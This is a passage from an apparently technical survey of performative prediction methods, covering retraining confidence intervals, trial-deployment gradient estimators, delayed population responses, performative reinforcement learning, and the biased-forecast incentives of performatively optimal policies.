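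The inequalities that Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas discuss require only that each observation has the same average given everything that came before, so the observations need not be independent. The difference between what a person reports and the true probability of that report meets this condition because it averages zero whatever policy the earlier data led to. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also provide limits that stay valid when the data determine when to stop, as in the seller's test.

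This doesn't fully settle the matter for the classifier, because training selects the classifier that fits these data best. A proof would need a bound that holds for all candidate classifiers at once. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the training data are independent draws from a fixed mixture of policies with random starting parameters. Their warm-up violates this assumption because each policy is an update of the previous one. An institution could satisfy the assumption by choosing its warm-up policies at random in advance, but it would have to use untrained policies on real applicants throughout the warm-up.

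### Confidence intervals for a retrained policy

An institution can put a confidence interval around its policy using a central limit theorem, which describes the distribution of the errors in large samples. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove such a theorem for repeated retraining in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. An extended version with the same title (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds gradient steps along the direct term. The number of rounds is fixed while the number of people per round grows, which suits institutions that can deploy only a few policies.

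Let G(θ) be the policy that retraining would produce from unlimited data under θ. A finite sample gives a slightly different policy, which then affects the population that supplies the next sample. The error after each round therefore has two sources:

new error ≈ new sampling error + a × old error,

where a is the slope of G. If sampling adds a variance of s² per round, the total variance v follows

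v(next round) = a² × v(this round) + s²

and approaches s²/(1 − a²). In the earlier example where each retraining multiplied θ by 0.75, this is 2.3 times s². An institution that computed its interval from the latest batch alone would use only s², and its supposed 95% intervals would contain the right value about 80% of the time.

Gao and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated loan market where higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. Each round had 10,000 borrowers, and the population reacted strongly to small changes in the policy. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and checked whether the intervals after 20 rounds contained the policy that retraining with unlimited data would have reached by then. Intervals based only on the latest batch contained it in 88.8% of runs, and intervals that also accounted for the inherited error contained it in 94.7%. The slope a was about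 0.57 in this experiment, for which the formula predicts 89% for intervals based only on the latest batch.

The correction hardly matters when reactions are weaker. Gao and colleagues also simulated an educational programme that supports students with low predicted success, and a system that learns which of a language model's two modes should answer each question. The slope was about 0.13 in the first simulation and 0.07 in the second. The formula squares the slope, so the inherited error widens the intervals by less than 1%.

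Most institutions would want an interval for the stable policy itself rather than for the policy that ideal retraining would have reached after 20 rounds. Li and colleagues obtain one by widening the interval for the 20-round policy by the greatest distance that could remain between the two. If the starting policy is at most 20 away from the stable one and each round multiplies the distance by at most 0.75, the allowance after 20 rounds is about 0.06. The institution must know this factor, or a safe upper limit for it. The factor depends on how strongly people react to every possible policy, so estimates near the current policy can't guarantee such a limit.

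An interval of this kind does not measure how good the stable policy is, and in this example that policy is the worst one available.

The same reasoning gives intervals for gradient ascent with both terms, but any bias in the gradient shifts these intervals. Suppose the original seller faces Poisson daily demand, averages sales over 100 days at each margin, takes steps of 0.1 times the estimated slope, and treats the response of demand as known. If the seller has the correct response, each step multiplies the old error in the margin by 0.8, and the 95% range settles at 5 ± 0.07. If the seller believes that demand falls half as fast as it really does, the range settles at 6.67 ± 0.07. The second range is as narrow as the first but lies far from the best margin, which is 5.

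Zhang and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than repeated retraining. Li and colleagues can still narrow the intervals by using additional data. When outcomes are expensive to collect, as with surveys, the institution can predict them for many more people and use the cases with known outcomes to correct the predictions. In a simulation with 2,000 additional people per round, using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions produced narrower intervals than ignoring the predictions or giving them full weight.

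To calculate any of these intervals, the institution needs the slope a, which depends on how the data distribution changes with the policy. Gao and colleagues estimate this change by also deploying slightly altered policies in each round, one for every parameter, and fitting a model of the score function to the results. This is feasible for a tax rate or a credit cutoff, but a network with 1,351 parameters would require 1,351 additional policies per round. The fitted score function is also the quantity missing from the response term. An institution that can make enough deployments to calculate a confidence interval for its stable policy could therefore use them to follow the full gradient and move away from that policy.

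## Measuring the response by trial deployments

An institution that can deploy several policies can measure how the data change when its current policy changes a little, by deploying slightly different versions of that policy and comparing the resulting data. It needs only this local response for its next gradient step, so it doesn't need a model of how people would respond to every possible policy.

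### Reading the slope from past policies

Gradient ascent changes the policy at every step anyway, so the institution's records contain some information about the response. Izzo and colleagues use these records in a method called performative gradient descent. The institution must know the family of the data distribution, such as normal with a fixed variance. For the first few steps, the method follows only the direct term. After that, it fits a straight line relating the differences between the current and recent policies to the changes in the distribution's parameters, and uses the slope in the response term.

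The original seller, whose customers buy 10 − θ units at margin θ, could start at a margin of 2 and sell 8 units. With a step size of 0.1, a step along the direct term raises the margin to 2.8, and sales fall to 7.2. Sales fell by 0.8 when the margin rose by 0.8, so the slope of demand is −1. The seller can now compute the full slope of profit, 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4, and use it to raise the margin to 3.24. Further steps lead to the best margin, 5.

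This works less well with noisy data. If each estimate of demand is off by at most e, the last step had length s, and M limits the curvature of demand, then the error in the estimated slope is at most

2e/s + Ms/2.

A short step between policies magnifies the noise in the estimated slope, though a long one lets curvature distort it. Gradient ascent takes shorter steps as it approaches the best policy, so the estimate gets worse just when the seller needs precision. Suppose the seller averages Poisson sales over 100 days at each margin. The standard error of the slope is about 0.5 between margins of 2 and 2.8, but about 16 between 4.9 and 4.92, while the true slope is −1. Comparing the current policy with older ones reduces the noise because they lie further away, but if demand is curved, the resulting slope may be out of date.

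Izzo and colleagues deal with this in their proof by assuming that the estimated gradient never falls below a minimum, which they interpret as a rule for when to stop. The best minimum is proportional to e^(1/5). If e shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the gradient at which training stops takes 1,024 times as many people per deployment. The proof covers a policy with one parameter and normally distributed data.

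The method did better in simulations than this bound suggests. In a spam filter whose targets adapt, its loss was about 9% lower than with gradient steps along the direct term. In a regression problem where the stable policy was far from the optimal one, its loss was more than ten times lower. These policies had one or two parameters, and when the population mixed two groups, the method received the true group of every data point.

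### How the method gets stuck

The method can estimate the response only in directions in which the policy has already moved. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, by Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, contains an example where the policy does not move. The policy has two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1. Deploying it produces data z with mean x + 0.5y + x², and the loss is z + y²/2. The direct term, which is the slope of the loss with the data held fixed, is 0 for x and equal to y for y. At the starting point, x = y = 0, both components are zero, although the response term is 1 for x and 0.5 for y. The first steps therefore leave the policy unchanged, so the records contain only one policy and the method cannot estimate the response term from them.

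Starting from a different point would only partly help. If y starts at 0.5, the direct term moves y, and the method can estimate how the data respond to y. But x never changes, so the fitted slope in x stays zero. The method would reach y = −0.5 and leave x at 0, for a performative risk of −0.125. The best policy is x = y = −0.5, with a risk of −0.375.

### Deploying a policy on each side

Hamaguchi and colleagues solve this problem by varying every parameter deliberately. Their distribution-shift-aware projected gradient method, or DSA-PGM, also assumes a known family of distributions. At each step the institution deploys its current policy, and then two more policies for each parameter, one with that parameter raised by δ and one with it lowered by δ. A policy with d parameters takes 2d + 1 deployments per step. The institution estimates the distribution's parameters β from each batch,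 and estimates the slope for one policy parameter as

[β(θ + δ) − β(θ − δ)] / (2δ).

It combines these slopes with the score function of the known family to get the response term, adds the direct term, and takes a gradient step.

A larger δ increases the bias of the slope estimate but reduces its variance. For a smooth response, the formula above equals the true slope plus about δ²/6 times the third derivative of β, so the squared bias grows as δ⁴. If each batch contains b people and each estimate of β has variance σ²/b, the variance of the slope estimate is σ²/(2δ²b). The squared bias and the variance are of the same order when δ is proportional to b^(−1/6), which gives a squared error of order b^(−2/3).

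Suppose, for example, that mean demand at margin θ is 10 − θ³/100, and the seller wants its slope at a margin of 5, which is −0.75. With 100 days of Poisson sales at each of the two trial margins, the errors are:

| Perturbation δ | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

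The best perturbation is about 2.5, so the seller should try margins as far apart as 2.5 and 7.5. With 64 times as many days, the best perturbation halves and the total error falls to about a quarter.

For the whole gradient, Hamaguchi and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

C₁/b + dC₂/b^(2/3),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the noise and on how smooth the loss and the response are. The first part comes from estimating the current distribution, and the second from measuring the slopes for d parameters. For large samples the second part dominates, so halving the typical error takes eight times as many people per deployment. An ordinary average needs only four times as many.

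A variant that uses fewer deployments measures all the slopes once and then refreshes them one parameter at a time, every few steps. Most steps need one deployment and the rest need three. This variant has no convergence proof, but it did well in the experiments.

### Four simulated problems

Hamaguchi and colleagues compared their two versions with retraining, performative gradient descent, a plug-in method that always fitted a straight-line response, and a search that used only measured losses. They gave every method the same total number of samples and ran ten trials on each problem.

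In the first problem, the data were normally distributed, and their mean shifted linearly with the policy's five parameters. The plug-in method performed best because its assumption was exactly right. The variant of DSA-PGM that uses fewer resources came second.

On the second problem, with parameters x and y, retraining and performative gradient descent stayed near their starting point. The plug-in method improved and then stalled, because a straight line cannot represent x². If its trial policies were spread evenly over the allowed range, the best-fitting slope in x would be 1, which would make x = −1 look best and give a risk of −0.125, a third of the possible improvement. Both versions of DSA-PGM and the search by measured losses came close to the optimum. The search ended slightly ahead of the DSA-PGM version that uses fewer resources.

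The third problem was to price ten goods, and the fourth was to train a spam filter with ten parameters. Both versions approached the best policy quickly. The version that needs fewer resources beat nearly all its rivals by a statistically significant margin on these problems. On pricing, however, its lead over the search that uses measured losses could have been due to chance.

These problems are easier than the theory's general case. In all four, the response is linear or quadratic, so its third derivative is zero and the formula for the slope has no bias at any δ. The experiments therefore don't test the compromise the theory is about. They also used large perturbations. In the main version of the second problem, δ was 1, which is half the width of the allowed range. A bank could rarely vary a real lending rule that much.

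### A trust region without a response model

DSA-PGM still needs the right family of distributions. Du and colleagues drop this requirement in Performative Trust-Region Optimization (PTRO), which measures how the decoupled value R(θ₁, θ₂) changes with θ₂ alone. The institution deploys a slightly changed policy but evaluates its current decision rule on the people who respond. Any difference in the average payoff comes only from the change in the population, so it gives the response term directly.

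At a margin of 2, the seller earns 16 a day. At a margin of 2.5, customers buy 7.5 units, which would have earned 15 at the old margin. The response slope is therefore (15 − 16)/0.5 = −2, which is the correct value. The seller doesn't need to specify a distribution for demand. With treatment policies, however, the institution would need estimated treatment effects to evaluate the old rule on the new population.

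The institution combines this slope with the known payoff to predict the value of nearby policies. It then deploys the policy with the highest predicted value in the trust region, which is the set of policies within a certain distance of the current one. If the measured improvement is a large enough fraction of the predicted improvement, the institution keeps the new policy and usually widens the region. Otherwise it returns to the old policy and narrows the region.

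For the seller at a margin of 2, the predicted profit after raising it by s is 16 + 6s. With a trust region of 6, the seller tries a margin of 8, expecting a profit of 52, but earns 16. The seller rejects that margin and halves the region to 3. The seller then tries a margin of 5, expecting 34, and earns 25. The gain of 9 is half the predicted gain of 18, enough to pass a threshold of 20%.

The test can accept a step even when measured profit falls, because Du and colleagues add an allowance for noise in the two measurements, equal to twice their expected error. If that error is 0.5, the allowance is 1. If the predicted gain is also 1 and measured profit falls by 0.5, the ratio is (−0.5 + 1)/1 = 0.5 and the step passes. The allowance keeps noise from often blocking good steps, but it can also let through a policy that is slightly worse.

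PTRO changes each parameter in only one direction, so each step takes d + 2 deployments, including the current policy and the trial. This saves deployments, but the bias of a one-sided comparison is proportional to the perturbation, rather than to its square as in a two-sided comparison. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many people per deployment instead of eight.

### Where the trust region helps

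Du and colleagues tested PTRO on real credit and income records with simulated responses. When everyone responded in the same linear way, performative gradient descent and a method that fits a linear shift reached smaller gradients than PTRO with the same number of samples. When two groups moved in opposite directions, or when their responses were nonlinear, PTRO reached the smallest gradients on both data sets. The linear-shift method ended one of these tests with a larger gradient than it started with.

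These are fair tests of misspecification, but they favour PTRO because the response term made up almost the entire gradient. A competing method that uses the direct term to choose its search directions therefore had little information to work with. The results also measure only the size of the gradient, not how many more loans a bank would decide correctly.

Further simulations tested the method with parts removed, on a problem with 100 parameters. Using the known payoff clearly worked better than measuring the whole gradient by trial. Adjusting the trust region's size also helped, because a small fixed region slowed early progress and a large one kept the policy further from the optimum. The acceptance test alone made little difference. With a fixed region, the method is likely to propose a similar step after rejecting a bad one.

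The number of trial deployments is easy to underestimate. In another test with 100 parameters, Du and colleagues report that PTRO needed about 15 deployments to reach a small gradient. That figure must count steps, since each step deploys 102 policies. The total is about 1,570 policies and, at 10,000 observations per policy, nearly 16 million observations.

### Comparing payoffs alone

Zeroth-order methods use even less structure, because they compare only the total payoffs of different policies. Some change one parameter at a time. Others pick a random direction u of length 1, deploy θ + δu and θ − δu, and estimate the gradient as

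d × [V(θ + δu) − V(θ − δu)] / (2δ) × u.

The factor d makes up for testing only one of d directions, so the estimate is right on average when δ is small. But its average squared length is d times that of the true gradient. For a network with 1,351 parameters, a typical estimate is therefore about 37 times as long as the true gradient and nearly perpendicular to it, even if the institution measures both payoffs exactly.

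The slope can also be estimated from a single deployment, as d × V(θ + δu)/δ × u, but this estimate is much noisier. At the seller's best margin of 5, with δ = 0.5, it is 49.5 or −49.5 with equal probability. The average is the correct slope of zero, but the seller would have to average a great many trials to get close to it. With two deployments, the profits at 4.5 and 5.5 are both 24.75, so the estimate is exactly zero.

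Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag (2026), in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing*, reduce the noise by changing how they draw the random directions. For convex problems whose objective may have kinks, their bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to its square as in the standard bound. Their bound on the number of measurements still grows with the square. The method therefore helps when each step requires heavy computation, but for an institution that experiments on people, the main burden is taking the measurements.

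### What the guarantees cost

The table compares how many observations the proofs require to reduce the gradient to size ε, ignoring constants. The figures for PTRO, performative gradient descent, guided search and the linear shift come from Du and colleagues, and the other two from Hamaguchi and colleagues. Guided search is a zeroth-order method that favours the direction of the direct term.

| Method | Main assumptions | Policies per step | Total observations | Increase needed to halve ε |
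|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a linear shift | Policy shifts all data linearly; strongly convex risk | Not stepwise | d/ε² | 4 times |
| Performative gradient descent | Known family; convex risk; one parameter | 1 | 1/ε^14 | 16,384 times |
| DSA-PGM | Known family; smooth response | 2d + 1 | d^2.5/ε^5 | 32 times |
| PTRO | Known payoff; smooth risk | d + 2 | d³/ε^6 | 64 times |
| Zeroth-order, one parameter at a time | Smooth risk | 2d | d^2.5/ε^5 | 32 times |
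| Guided zeroth-order search | Known payoff; smooth risk | 3 | d⁴/ε^6 | 64 times |

The original guarantee for the linear shift bounds excess risk, so the first row is based on the assumption that a policy with excess risk of about ε² has a gradient of about ε, which is typical near a smooth optimum.

Du and colleagues take their figure for performative gradient descent from the original theorem, whose guarantee near the optimum is weak. Hamaguchi and colleagues give d^1.5/ε^4 under stronger assumptions and warn that the method may fail without them. The two figures differ so much in practice that neither is much use for planning an experiment.

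More surprisingly, DSA-PGM has the same rate as zeroth-order search, even though it uses knowledge of the loss and the family of distributions. Both methods estimate a slope by comparing deployments on either side, and both require the same compromise in choosing δ. If they use random directions instead of one parameter at a time, both rates improve to d²/ε^5. The extra knowledge can still reduce the constants, but not in every problem. For example, for the seller at a margin of 5 with δ = 0.5, the variance of the estimated slope of profit is about 250/b with either method.

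These are upper bounds, and in simulations the number of deployments PTRO needed grew more slowly with the number of parameters than its bound suggests. Even so, both methods need too many deployments to be practical for large networks. For a network with 1,351 parameters, one step would take 2,703 deployments with DSA-PGM and 1,353 with PTRO. Du and colleagues suggest measuring the response to a few quantities that people react to, rather than to every parameter. The evaluation vector of Chen and colleagues is one example.

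### A different rule for each person

An institution that can treat people individually can run its trials within one deployment by giving each person a slightly different, randomly chosen rule. Izzo and colleagues point out that Munro's method allows this, while their own requires the same rule for everybody at any given time.

Suppose an online shop sells at a margin of θ = 4, and each visitor buys with probability 1 − θ/10. The shop randomly assigns 5,000 visitors to a margin of 3.5 and another 5,000 to a margin of 4.5. On average, 65% of the first group and 55% of the second buy, so the shop earns 2.275 per visitor in the first group and 2.475 in the second. The estimated slope of profit per visitor with respect to the margin is therefore 0.2 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04.

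The advantage grows with the number of parameters, because the institution can vary them all at once, raising or lowering each one independently for each person. It estimates the slope for one parameter by comparing the people for whom that parameter was raised with those for whom it was lowered. With ten parameters and 10,000 people, each comparison uses all 10,000. Testing one parameter at a time would split them into 20 groups of 500 and make the standard errors about three times as large.

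The comparison fails if people also react to the rules applied to others. Customers who discover that others pay less may leave in protest, which they would not do if the shop changed everyone's price. Competition also causes a problem when an institution has a limited number of places, because whether someone gets a place depends on how others behave, and the cutoff moves with everyone's efforts. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies this setting, where the institution wants the best policy at equilibrium, once the cutoff has adjusted.

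A simple experiment does not measure how the admissions cutoff adjusts to a new policy. Suppose a college gives some applicants a slightly higher weight on language scores and others a slightly lower one. The changes roughly cancel across applicants, so the cutoff stays the same. If the college raised the weight for everyone, more people would study and the cutoff would have to rise.

The college can account for this by also varying the cutoff from person to person. Suppose the experiment shows these effects per applicant:

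| Change | Share admitted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weight raised by one unit, same cutoff | +6 percentage points | +0.10 |
| Cutoff raised by one point, same weight | −3 percentage points | −0.04 |

If the college raises the weight for everyone, it must also raise the cutoff by two points to keep the number of places constant. The total effect on the payoff is 0.10 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.02. Using only the first experiment's estimate of 0.10 would overstate the benefit by a factor of five.

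### Who pays for the trials

Trial policies cost money even when the institution chooses them well. Suppose the original seller is already at the best margin, 5, and tests 5 + δ and 5 − δ for b days each. Each trial day earns δ² less than usual, so the test costs 2bδ². With Poisson sales, the variance of the estimated slope of demand is 2.5/(δ²b), so the cost times the variance is always 5. A standard error of 0.1 therefore costs 500, or 20 days of profit, whatever δ is. The seller can lose 1 a day for 500 days (δ = 1) or 0.25 a day for 2,000 days (δ = 0.5).

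The time that trial deployments take may matter more than the money they cost. A college that admits students once a year and adjusts ten parameters would need 21 years for a single step of DSA-PGM if it applied one rule to each year's applicants. It could divide one year's applicants among the 21 rules, but it would have to tell similar applicants that different rules apply to them, and each group would supply less data.

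A customer who sees a high price can shop elsewhere, but an applicant rejected under a trial rule may lose a year of education. People may also spend months preparing for a rule that the institution soon withdraws. Lenient trials can do harm too, if a bank lends to people who then default. Du and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory deployments may affect people even when the institution rejects the trial step. The acceptance test only decides which policy comes next, so it doesn't protect the people whose data it uses.

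Smaller perturbations limit the harm to each person, but the institution then has to involve more people to get the same precision. A college with spare places could instead use one-sided comparisons, testing only changes that make admission easier, so that it never rejects anyone its current rule would accept. Its estimates would be more biased than with two-sided comparisons. Du and colleagues also suggest reusing data from earlier deployments and restricting trials to policies that meet safety constraints, but PTRO does neither yet.

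## Responses that build up over time

The methods so far assume that people have finished reacting by the time the institution collects its data. But borrowers may need months to pay off a debt, and customers who dislike a higher price may take weeks to find another shop. Data collected sooner understate the response.

Suppose the original seller's customers would eventually buy 10 − θ units a day at margin θ, but each week demand closes only a fifth of the remaining gap to that level. The seller has kept its margin at 5 for a long time and earns 25 a day. It then raises the margin to 6. In the first week demand falls only from 5 to 4.8, so daily profit rises to 28.8. Profit stays above 25 for eight weeks but eventually settles at 24.

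A seller who looks only at the first week concludes that raising the margin by one unit lowers demand by 0.2 units, when the eventual drop is 1 unit. If the seller uses 0.2 in the response term and changes the margin slowly enough for demand to keep up, gradient ascent stops where 10 − θ = 0.2θ, at a margin of 8.33, which earns 13.9 a day. Measuring too early causes the same kind of gradient bias as a wrong response model.

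### Predicting where people will settle

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data distribution depend on both the deployed policy and the previous distribution, which acts as the population's state. The model covers groups that acquire information and resources at different speeds, and so react to the same rule at different times. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the usual goal in this setting is to find the policy with the lowest long-term performative risk, which is its loss on the distribution that would result if the institution kept that policy in place forever.

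An institution could wait for people to settle after every change, but it would have to keep many bad policies in force for a long time. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid the wait by estimating how the population moves from one deployment to the next. Let μ be the mean of the data, and suppose

new μ = m(θ, old μ).

Once people have settled, μ no longer changes, so μ = m(θ, μ). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

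long-run slope = a + c × long-run slope, and so long-run slope = a/(1 − c),

where a is the immediate effect of the policy on μ and c is the share of an earlier difference in μ that carries over to the next round.

The seller can find both numbers in two weeks. Raising the margin from 5 to 6 lowers demand from 5 to 4.8 in the first week, so a is −0.2. If the seller keeps the margin at 6, demand falls to 4.64 in the second week. The margin was the same in both weeks, but the second week started with demand 0.2 lower than the first did and ended with it 0.16 lower, so c is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. The long-run slope is −0.2/(1 − 0.8) = −1, which is correct.

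Dividing by 1 − c makes this estimate sensitive to small errors in c when people adapt slowly. If the seller estimates c as 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimated long-run slope is −2 instead of −1. If customers close only a fiftieth of the gap each week, a is −0.02 and c is 0.98, and overestimating c by 0.01 doubles the estimated slope.

With d policy parameters, a and c become matrices, and Izzo and colleagues estimate them from at least 2d recent deployments. They add small random changes to the policy so that it moves in every direction. The method requires a known family of distributions and a population that settles in the same place wherever it started. The convergence guarantee is weak, because halving its bound on the gradient requires 1,024 times as many deployments and about a million times as many people in each.

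The method did much better than this in simulations. In one, the influence of the population's starting point took 64 deployments to fall by 99%, but the method came close to the best policy within 50. Competing methods that waited for people to settle, or that compared payoffs alone, did worse the more slowly people adapted. In a simulated spam filter, the method found the best policy in 6 deployments, while gradient steps along the direct term ended with a loss about 10% higher. The simulated populations always settled, and nothing else disturbed them.

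Real populations also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds such changes, which make the stable and optimal policies move over time. The institution then has to track these policies, and it may mistake an outside trend for a delayed reaction to its own policy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* allows the data to depend in any way on all earlier deployments. It guarantees a stable sequence of policies, meaning that no single fixed policy would have done better on the data the sequence produced.

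Long-term risk also ignores what happens before people settle. A seller who cares about profits along the way has a reason to exploit slow customers. If each week's profit counts γ times as much as the previous week's, the best margin to hold in the long run satisfies

10 − θ = 0.2θ/(1 − 0.8γ).

The solution is 8.33 when γ is 0, 5.83 when γ is 0.9, and close to 5 when γ is close to 1. So the margin of 8.33, which came from measuring the response too early, is also the best choice for a seller who doesn't care about the future.

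### When the policy changes the rules of the environment

Reinforcement learning treats such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the institution observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The probability of each next state depends on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor. Earlier formulas used γ for the curvature of a loss.

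In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy influences which states occur but doesn't change the rewards or transition probabilities. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both depend on the deployed policy. For instance, if a company's self-driving cars always stop for pedestrians, people may learn this and start crossing in front of them. The same action in the same state then leads to different results than it would under a more assertive policy.

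The definitions of stable and optimal policies still apply. One of the paper's examples has a single state, and the policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The rewards are 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b (the paper also allows coefficients other than 0.2). At any θ above zero, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes b and earns 0.5 per step. But taking a occasionally raises the reward for b, and the average reward, 0.5 + 0.2θ(1 − 2θ), peaks at 0.525 when θ is a quarter.

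Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the institution adds a penalty that favours spreading its visits over many states and actions. The weight on this penalty must exceed

12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions react to the policy. With 64 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the weight must be about 200 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum never exceeds 10, so the retrained policy would practically ignore them. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the approach to problems with very many states, but also aim for stability.

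### The performative policy gradient

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, aim for the optimal policy instead. They start from the standard policy gradient, which averages, over the steps of many runs,

γ^t × A(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and ∇ lists the slopes for all policy parameters. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow the policy there. This is the direct term. Their theorem adds two terms for the response of the environment:

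γ^t × A(s, a) × ∇log P(s′ | s, a) and γ^t × ∇r(s, a),

where P is the probability of the next state s′ and r is the reward, both under the deployed policy.

The transition term is wrong as printed, because it always averages zero. The advantage doesn't depend on which state comes next, and the average of ∇log P over the next state is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. Suppose a shop gives a discount to a share θ of its visitors. Its reputation for discounts makes every visitor, discounted or not, return with probability θ. A return is worth 10 one step later, γ is 0.9, and the discount itself costs nothing. The value is then 9θ, with slope 9. But both actions are equally good for any given visitor, so the advantage is zero and so is the theorem's gradient. The correct transition term is

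γ^t × γV(s′) × ∇log P(s′ | s, a),

where V(s′) is the value of the state that follows. In the example it gives 9.

The published algorithm largely avoids this mistake because it replaces the exact advantage with the rewards collected on each run minus an estimate of the state's value, and those rewards depend on the next state. But the mistake affects the convergence proof for the paper's main example, which uses the printed formula and then drops the transition term on the grounds that it can't be negative. That term has the same sign as the advantage, which can be negative.

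The algorithm also does not learn how the environment responds. It needs ∇log P and ∇r as inputs, and in the main example Basu and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in the policy parameters and that transition probabilities belong to an exponential family with known features. An institution that doesn't know these derivatives would have to estimate them, and a wrong response model would bias the estimates.

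Even if the proof were sound, its guarantee would be weak. It places the best policy found within ε + O(1/(1 − γ)) of the optimum, and only the ε shrinks with more training. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the remaining error is of the same order as the whole range. With γ = 0.9 and the hidden constant set to 1, values run from −10 to 10 and the guarantee allows an error of 10, so a policy with value 0 would satisfy it even if the best policy had value 10. Basu and colleagues note that the remaining error disappears if the policy's effect on the environment fades over time.

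In the experiment, two agents jointly steer through an 8-by-8 grid, and one reacts to the other's policy. The new method reached a value of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while a retraining method stayed near 0. These numbers are hard to interpret. The largest listed costs are 0.5 for a hazard and 0.05 for an intervention, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum can't exceed 5.5 in magnitude. The retraining method also used a penalty weight of 0.1, far below what its theorem requires.

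### Optimal and stable policies without a response formula

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the gradient by comparing the values of slightly altered policies, so they don't need the derivatives of the environment. They then move towards the policy that looks best according to that gradient. They also add a bonus for randomness in the policy. If this bonus is large enough relative to the environment's response, every policy with zero gradient is optimal for the objective that includes the bonus, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a bad one.

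This condition is very strict, because the bonus also enlarges the error caused by shifting transitions. In an example with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the most favourable case is that every policy visits all states equally often. Even then, by the paper's formula, no bonus is large enough unless the transition sensitivity ε_p is below about two millionths, so the theorem covers only environments that barely react to the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments the method found better policies than retraining did.

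Results on stability are also weaker here than in ordinary performative prediction, where an institution that draws its policy at random from a suitable collection can reach stability on average however abruptly people react. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this is only partly true when actions have later consequences. Such a random mixture can always become locally stable, meaning no small change would improve it while the environment stays as it is. The gap to local stability shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds.

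Global stability requires that no other policy, however different, would do better in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal constructs a case in which a mixture is perfectly locally stable but no mixture comes close to global stability, because a very different policy would visit states that the current policies rarely reach.

If transition probabilities vary by at most ε_P between policies, the gap in global stability falls to about γε_P/(1 − γ)³. When the institution learns only from its own runs, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than about γε_P/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, with constants set to 1, these figures are 9 and 0.09, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10. Because they are so far apart, it is still quite unclear how much stability an institution can achieve.

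### What the response term rewards

The optimal policy changes people in the way that best serves the institution's payoff. Izzo and colleagues point out that a "favorable" data distribution is one that suits only the model's goal, which may simply mean that people become easier to classify. In the college example, the response term rewarded studying, which also helps applicants, but the formula would have rewarded any other change that raised the payoff equally.

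A forecaster, for example, gains when people become more predictable. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study this for yes-or-no outcomes. If a share q of cases are a yes and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part is the uncertainty that remains even when f forecasts q perfectly. If forecasts influence outcomes, the forecaster can reduce this uncertainty by pushing q towards 0 or 1, and may accept a less accurate f to do so.

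One of their cases is a company that forecasts how often its drug works. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients without any forecast, and the placebo effect raises or lowers the cure rate by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above or below 60%. An honest forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.240. The forecast with the lowest error is 63.3%, which raises the cure rate to 60.7% and lowers the error to 0.239. The company therefore reduces its error by 0.3% by overstating the resulting cure rate by 2.7 points.

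The exaggeration grows when effects build up. The table uses the paper's long-run formulas for the case where the company updates its forecasts only after patients have responded. Without forecasts, half of any gap between the cure rate and 60% would carry over to the next period, and γ is 0.9. The table also includes negative feedback, where people act against the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road forecast to be busy.

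| Feedback | Method | Long-run forecast | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.2) | Retraining | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive (0.2) | Performatively optimal | 68.8% | 62.9% |
| Negative (−0.2) | Retraining | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Negative (−0.2) | Performatively optimal | 54.1% | 55.3% |

With positive feedback, the optimal method makes biased forecasts and shifts the population, while retraining does neither. With negative feedback, the optimal method shifts the population slightly less than retraining does, but its forecasts are still biased. Tsoy and colleagues also find that traffic can swing back and forth between two roads when negative feedback is strong and updates are rapid.

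These effects are harmful only in some cases. More cures are good for patients, but exaggerated forecasts make it harder to find the best drug. The model has a single average and a linear response, but the incentive to reduce uncertainty also exists for many other kinds of outcome.

### Recommenders that change what people like

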